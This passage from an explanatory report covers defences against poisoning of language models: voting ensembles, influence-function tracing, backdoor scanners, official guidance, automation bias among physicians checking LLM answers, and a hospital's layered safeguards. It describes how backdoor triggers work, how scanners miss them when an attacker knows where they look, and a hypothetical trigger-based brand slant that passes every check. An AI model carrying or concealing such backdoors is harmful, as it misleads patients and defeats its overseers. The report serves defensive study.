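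The guarantee holds no matter how well the poisoned examples are designed, and whether or not anyone could recognise them. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. This matters little for an easy task, such as reading handwritten digits. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 digits among 3,000 models, about 20 per model, and the vote was right 93% of the time. At least half of the test images were guaranteed to keep the right answer after 509 changes to the training set. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the reviewer study, 50 models reached only 70% accuracy, and the guarantee covered nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee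 to five changes.

In one variant, every model learned from all the photographs but only from its own share of the labels. With 50 models, this variant was about 91% accurate. It protects only against wrong labels, so it would not help with pretraining, where the text itself may be poisoned.

Splitting the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek's larger model among 100 models would give each 330 billion, not much more than the largest models in the gibberish experiments received. Training 100 models of the same size on these shares would take about as much computation as training one on all the text, but each would be far weaker. Answering a question would also take 100 times as much computation. Giving each model 33 trillion tokens of its own would require 100 times as much text and training.

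Even that would guarantee too little, because to withstand 250 planted documents, the developer would need at least 500 models that agree almost unanimously. Chatbots also write long answers that seldom match word for word, which makes votes hard to count. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, from an unproved conjecture, that partition voting gives nearly the best possible guarantee if its models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. If so, a better way of combining votes is unlikely to remove the need for so many models.

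An organisation could still use the method for a small classifier that sorts letters or checks invoices. Asking three commercial chatbots the same question doesn't give the same protection, because one false web page may be in the training data of all three.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Training data attribution starts with a model's answer and looks for the training examples that influenced it most. The best-known methods, called influence functions, estimate how the answer would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. The basic formula is

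influence = *g*<sub>answer</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>document</sub>

Here the two *g*'s describe how the loss on the answer and on the document changes as each parameter changes. *H* describes how steeply the total loss curves in each direction, like *h* in the bowl example from section three. A document gets a high score if training on it pushes the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely, especially in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because a small push there moves them a long way. In a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

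Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these approximations on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained a second model without the sentences that had taught the first a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If the second model did not learn it, they could check whether an influence function picked out the removed sentences.

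Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained one grammatical pattern, but for another pattern, at most 30% did. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both the city and the country. With one method, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one. Someone tracing the false dose might therefore get a list of mostly harmless pages that mention the drug.

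These models were tiny, but larger ones may not be much easier to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. In other work they cite, ordinary keyword search was better than one influence method at finding statements of a fact. An investigator with the training data should probably start by searching for the drug's name near "80 mg".

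Deleting the documents that state a claim may not remove it either. The figures for the Wikipedia-trained model imply that it had learned about 660 facts supported by at least ten sentences. It lost only 261 of them when the team removed the supporting sentences, perhaps because it could infer the others from related text. A planted falsehood would normally have less support elsewhere, so deleting the documents that state it might work better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores poorly predicted the effects of removing examples or changing their weight.

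This matters if people want to use attribution to assign blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For instance, a developer sued over a wrong answer could report only the method that points to an outside website. Attribution also needs the model's parameters, the training data and a suspicious answer to start from, so it only helps after the error has been noticed.

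### Scanning the finished model

Some scanners look for backdoors without using the training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one from Microsoft that makes use of the tendency of models to memorise text. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
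2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. A trigger tends to make the model's next words more predictable and less dependent on the question.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

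The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The team planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself by fine-tuning. The study did not test whether the scanner works when a few hundred poisoned documents are scattered through the pretraining data, which a model might memorise much less well than fine-tuning data.

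Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Triggers without fixed wording may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. But the test used a single setting, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's method.

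Other scanners examine the parameters directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. The models had fewer than 500 million parameters. The scanner failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew where it looked, and hiding the trigger didn't make the backdoor less effective.

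People often share small files of added parameters that change the style or subject of an image generator's output. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks these files for backdoors, and it raised no false alarms in tests with 120 clean files for each type of attack. The clean and backdoored files had the same training settings, so the scanner wasn't relying on a difference in settings to tell them apart.

Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations while it processes a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this method to separate inputs with a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Finding an unknown trigger is harder. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless Latin trigger during pretraining. The trigger made the model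 switch from English to French, but internal tests for language indicated English until late in the calculation, so a scanner looking for early signs of French would have missed it.

None of these scanners works on a commercial model that customers reach only over the internet, but customers can still question the model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge the replies. The judge flagged a problem in every test of models with a constant hidden preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated audit with longer conversations barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

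| Check | What the checker needs | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or removing duplicates | Training data | The developer, or anyone if the data is open |
| Tracing an answer | Training data, parameters and a suspicious answer | The developer, or anyone if the data and parameters are open |
| Scanning for backdoors | Parameters | Anyone who can download the model |
| Questioning the model | Access to its answers | Any customer |

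### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice on this subject is the joint guidance of May 2025. Its authors include the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it.

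Much of the NSA guidance concerns ordinary data security, such as encryption, access controls and safe deletion. To counter poisoning, it recommends authoritative sources, signed records, anomaly detection and groups of models that vote. It says that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until there is some way to establish trust in it. It also says that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data on the scale of the web, and calls such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

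An organisation that uses someone else's model should seek a formal certificate that the training data contains no *known* compromised data. A developer could honestly sign this even if the data contained planted documents that nobody had discovered. The certificate would be more useful if the developer also had to disclose its filtering methods and test results, which the guidance describes as the ideal.

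The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This should help against a false dose or a hidden preference, but it did little to stop a backdoor in the gibberish experiments, published later in 2025.

The guidance also says that a sudden change in a system's performance is more likely to indicate an attack, while a gradual change is more likely to mean that the world has changed since training. This distinction may help an organisation that keeps retraining its model. It wouldn't reveal a false claim planted in the model before the organisation started using it, because performance would never change.

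The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, which it revised in March 2025. The taxonomy distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole system from poisoning that changes answers to particular inputs or plants a backdoor. NIST recommends using hashes to check downloaded web data, but warns that poison in a very large training set may be hard to detect.

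### Decisions left to people

*TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for data that combines text with other media, warns that filters can remove more from some sources than from others. A filter that treats edited English as normal might discard many posts by people writing in a second language. The developer would need to check what the filter removes from each source and decide whether the protection is worth losing good text. *TraceGuard* also cautions that removing an example doesn't prove that its contributor meant harm.

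People also have to judge what the software flags. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 model files. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". Rejecting every suspicious file would have left an organisation with no model to use, and accepting them all would have let in a backdoor. To tell the backdoored file from the clean ones, an expert would have to examine the scanner's evidence, perhaps by testing the possible triggers it found.

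An organisation's choice of sources matters most for its own fine-tuning data, because it can select every item. A hospital might exclude web pages and use only its own drug reference, manufacturers' leaflets and notices from the regulator. If a leaflet and a notice gave different doses, a pharmacist would have to decide which to include, and the ledger could record who chose and when.

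## Do people checking the model's answers catch the errors that remain?

An organisation can check a model's answers without seeing its training data or parameters. If it bought a model that learned something false in pretraining, this is the only check it can carry out itself. The check also works whatever caused the error. A pharmacist who notices that "80 mg" is twice the safe dose can correct the dose without knowing whether it came from an attacker, a typing error or an old web page.

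People checking a model's answers can miss errors because they tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before chatbots existed, and recent experiments have measured it in physicians who received wrong advice from language models. None of these experiments used a poisoned model, but the physicians, like readers of a poisoned answer, had to find a mistake in fluent and mostly sensible text.

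### Trained physicians and deliberate errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

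Three reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received sound recommendations on three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group must have scored about 28 points lower on the others. Using the recommendations was also optional, and NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service, reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

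The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. To find that out, researchers need to know what each physician thought before seeing the model's answer.

### How often physicians reject a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, but CORA made some of its own, which the invitation to take part did not mention.

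CORA raised the physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with it. But we can also use the published counts to separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

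When CORA was wrong, the physicians ended up with the right answer in only about a third of the 92 decisions. They started with a wrong answer in 44 and never reached the right one. They started with the right answer in the other 48 but gave it up in 17.

Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation.

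These last figures come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't control how convincing the citations were, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. But earlier work suggests the same thing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of each recommendation.

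Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they calculate it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the system's wrong one. But the 560 include all the assessments in which this could not happen, because the system was right or the expert was already wrong. The same calculation would give a rate of 2% for the dermatology decisions, where the 17 reversals were 35% of the cases in which a reversal was possible. The tumour experts switched from wrong to right only 29 times after seeing the system's estimate, so their changes added more errors than they corrected.

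People are likely to miss more errors when errors are rare, as happens in baggage screening, and errors are probably rarer in ordinary work than they were in the 2025 trial. Half of the recommendations in the trial's flawed group contained an error, whereas a hospital's staff might see hundreds of good answers between bad ones.

### Green's case against human oversight

Many policies nevertheless rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

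Suppose a supplier sells a hospital a chatbot on the condition that a clinician checks every answer. This reassures the board, so the hospital buys a system it might otherwise have rejected. When a wrong dose gets through, the supplier can blame the clinician, who had forty other answers to check that morning and no practical way of finding the error.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then review and approve the case through a democratic process.

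The medical experiments support the first part of his argument, but not in its strongest form. Physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, but not always, and in the dermatology study they were more accurate with the system than without it. The second part is about how institutions behave, which an experiment with written cases can't test.

### Would better conditions help?

One reply to Green is that organisations set the task up badly. Overseers might do much better with training, enough time, real authority to refuse, and sources of information other than the model. The evidence that these measures help is uneven.

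**Training** didn't prevent the fall in scores in the 2025 trial. It may have made the fall smaller, but every participant had been trained, so there was no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also had no untrained group.

Reviewers often have little time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change the rate of harmful reversals, which stayed at about 7%, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. More time might therefore make errors smaller but not rarer, though the experiment had too little usable data for a firm statistical test.

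Giving people the authority to reject a model's answers isn't enough to ensure they catch its errors. The physicians in the 2025 trial could ignore ChatGPT, and those in the dermatology study had the final say on every answer. Overruling the system may be even harder in a real workplace, where they may have to explain the decision to a manager.

The evidence on **independent sources** is the hardest to interpret. In the 2025 trial, physicians could use conventional resources but were not required to look up the doubtful point. In the dermatology study, they saw real textbook passages, but CORA had selected them and the instructions prohibited consulting anything else. Neither study tested requiring staff to look up a particular fact in a source that the model had not selected, as a careful organisation would.

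The most encouraging result comes from a warning about specific answers, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three other language models of different families.

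The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from slight to large. Because they saw both kinds of cue together, the trial can't show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three recommendations are wrong.

### What European law requires

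The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, which Annex III of the Act lists, and AI that is part of products such as medical devices, which Annex I covers. The law's text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

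- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

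The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training, which covers AI systems of every risk level. Organisations no longer have to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about AI, and only have to support the development of that knowledge.

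In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many of the bias's causes, such as workload and the working environment. That organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, but it has no duty to make them aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat this duty as a matter of simply giving users a notice, and argue that the law should instead require measures that make the bias less likely.

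The 2025 trial suggests they are right to worry about notices. Its participants had 20 hours of training in how to question a model's output, far more than any notice could provide, but the wrong recommendations still misled many of them. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know the right decision to prove that automation bias occurred.

The article may not cover a hospital's chatbot. A tool that recommends treatment may count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date, but a general assistant that staff use to draft letters may not be high-risk.

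### Screening answers against a table of medical facts

Software doesn't get tired, so it could check every answer before a person sees it. Alber's team, whose poisoned models produced more harmful medical text, proposed such a screen in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* and reported that it caught 91.9% of harmful content.

The screen compares answers with a *knowledge graph*, a large collection of statements that each link two concepts by a relation, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". The team's graph held 416,302 statements about 21,706 medical concepts, which other researchers had extracted by computer from the PubMed archives of medical papers. GPT-4 breaks an answer down into statements of the same form. A second, smaller program then finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".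 If the graph doesn't contain the matched statement, the screen treats it as possibly false and flags the whole passage. Another step reverses this test for negative statements, so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as correct only if the graph lacks the positive version.

Three measures describe how well such a screen works:

recall = harmful passages flagged / all harmful passages

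precision = harmful passages flagged / all passages flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of harmful content the screen catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The abstract gives a recall of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7%, which together imply a precision of about 80%, so about one alarm in five was false.

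Precision depends on how common harmful passages are. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* also gives the screen's accuracy, the share of all passages it classified correctly, as 78.1%. The four figures are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the screen flagged 56% of the harmless ones. The table applies the same rates to a hospital where 2% of answers are harmful.

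| Per 1,000 passages | The test | A hospital with 2% harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 657 | 18 |
| Harmful, missed | 58 | 2 |
| Harmless, flagged | 161 | 554 |
| Harmless, passed | 124 | 426 |
| Precision | 80% | 3% |

In the hospital, about 31 of every 32 alarms would be false, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The F1 is also less impressive than it looks, because a screen that flagged every passage in the test would have had a recall of 100%, a precision of 71% and an F1 of 83%.

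The false alarms probably come mostly from gaps in the graph, since the screen flags statements missing from the graph whether they are true or false. The team also tried a graph that contained only about 11% of the true relationships they checked. Its recall was slightly higher, at 94.5%, because a screen with very few facts to match flags nearly everything. A more complete graph should reduce the false alarms. Better extraction would help less with recall, which rose only to 93.0% when people did GPT-4's part of the work.

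The screen is also poorly suited to catching wrong doses. The supplement lists relations such as "may treat", "may cause" and "interacts with", and none includes a quantity, so an answer that recommends the right drug for a disease at twice the safe dose could still match the graph.

The check's value against poisoning depends on the graph and the error coming from different sources. A graph made from medical papers is a good check on claims planted in web comments but a weaker one on false papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, studies how an attacker might use a language model to corrupt such graphs. The invented eye disease in section five reached a peer-reviewed journal without any attack on a graph.

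### Does a second model help?

It is cheaper to ask another company's model the same question and have staff look into any disagreement. Suppose that the first model gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and that when it does, the second gives the same wrong answer with probability *c*. The share of answers in which both make the same mistake, so that nobody sees a disagreement, is

*p* × *c*

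Suppose the first model gets 1% of its answers wrong, or 100 in 10,000. If the second model repeats only 5% of those mistakes, comparing the two models' answers misses 5 errors. If it repeats 80% of them, the comparison misses 80 and catches only 20.

The value of *c* is probably low for a slip that one model happens to make, and for poison that reached only one of the models, for instance through the examples one company bought for post-training or the hospital's own fine-tuning data. But if an attacker filled the web with pages giving the wrong dose, both companies may have collected them, and *c* could be close to 1. It will also be high if the hospital gives both models the same false document. A second model should therefore answer the question without seeing the first model's answer or the documents that model was given.

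The traffic-light trial tested a case that favoured the light. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. If all four models had learned the same falsehood, the light might have shown green beside a wrong answer. Judging by the effect of convincing citations in the dermatology study, that could leave physicians worse off than having no light. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true, though disagreement is still a good reason to look it up.

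### A hospital with a bought model

A hospital, for example, might pay for access to a frontier model, fine-tune it on 10,000 of the hospital's own letters, and connect it to an index of 600 guidelines and drug leaflets. Staff would use the model to answer questions about medicines and draft discharge letters. To guard against poisoning, the hospital could divide its staff's time among five jobs.

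Two people read each letter in the fine-tuning data, and a pharmacist checks every dose. This takes a few weeks of work and should catch most plain errors, such as an old limit copied into dozens of letters. It won't catch a pattern across letters that are each correct, such as always recommending the same brand, unless somebody also compares letters of the same kind.

Each retrieval document has a named owner and a review date. The owner reads the plain text that the model will receive, which shows any line hidden on the page in white type. This review catches false doses, outdated leaflets and hidden instructions. The owner will miss a false figure that they believe is correct.

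**Testing the model with private questions.** The hospital's pharmacists write the kind of dose questions suggested in section six, with ten wordings for each of 400 drugs. Software compares the 4,000 answers with the hospital's drug reference, so the pharmacists need to read only the mismatches. If poisoning makes the model give the wrong dose for one drug 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten answers reveals it is

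1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%

With only three wordings, the chance would be 66%. Clinicians also add longer tasks, such as drafting a letter for an invented patient, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still include a false claim in a longer text.

The hospital keeps the test questions private because, if it published them with the answers, they might end up in a later model's training data and make that model look better than it is. An attacker could also read the questions and target a drug they don't cover. The supplier still receives every question, so the contract should forbid training on them. Staff repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

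This step is good at finding false claims that the model learned from the web, but almost useless against a backdoor.

**Looking up high-stakes answers.** Before anyone acts on the model's dose for a dangerous drug, a pharmacist looks up the dose in the hospital's reference, preferably before seeing the model's answer. If 60 of the day's answers concern such drugs and each lookup takes two minutes, this takes two hours. It is the only one of the five jobs that works well against a backdoor, because the pharmacist can spot the wrong dose in the answer without knowing the trigger. The lookup works whatever caused the error, as long as the reference doesn't contain the same mistake.

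Looking up the model's claims can't catch every error. Nobody will look up every sentence of every discharge letter, and a lookup starts from something the answer states. If the model leaves out a warning about a drug interaction, the pharmacist has to notice that it is missing.

The hospital names a person who can switch the model off at any hour, and keeps a way of working without it. Withdrawing a version this way limits how many patients one error can affect, but it doesn't find errors.

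Staff need to know where the error came from before they permanently withdraw anything. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a review written for health systems, warns that people can mistake a fault from training for an attack on the running system. To check whether a retrieved document caused the error, staff can repeat the question several times with retrieval turned off, as with web search in section five. If the error remains, they can try the same question on the supplier's original model, without the hospital's fine-tuning. If the error appears there too, it came from the supplier, through either poisoning or an ordinary mistake.

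Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version is still available and doesn't share the fault. Two versions trained on much the same web pages may have learned the same falsehood, and the supplier may retire the old one. Chanda and colleagues used an open-weight model for their physician study partly because, they say, a clinic can't ensure that it keeps using the same version of a service reached only over the internet. A hospital that buys such a service should ask for notice of changes and a period in which both the old and new versions are available.

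| Poison | Step most likely to catch it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in the hospital's letters | Reading the fine-tuning data | Letters that are each correct but share a pattern |
| False document in the index | Reviewing the documents | Errors that the reviewer also believes |
| False claim learned from the web | Private questions, then lookups | Claims on untested subjects in routine answers |
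| Backdoor that gives a wrong dose | Lookups | Wrong statements in answers that nobody looks up |
| Slant or omission that appears only with a trigger | None reliably | Most of it |

The last kind can pass every step. Suppose a manufacturer's planted web pages have taught the model to recommend one brand of wound dressing, but only when the patient's notes mention diabetes. The brand is suitable but costs three times as much as the alternatives. The hospital's letters and documents are clean, and the private questions ask about doses. A nurse who looks up the dressing will find that it is safe for the patient. Because no single letter contains an error, reviewers would have to compare many letters about diabetic patients to see the pattern. Whoever pays for the dressings might notice it first.
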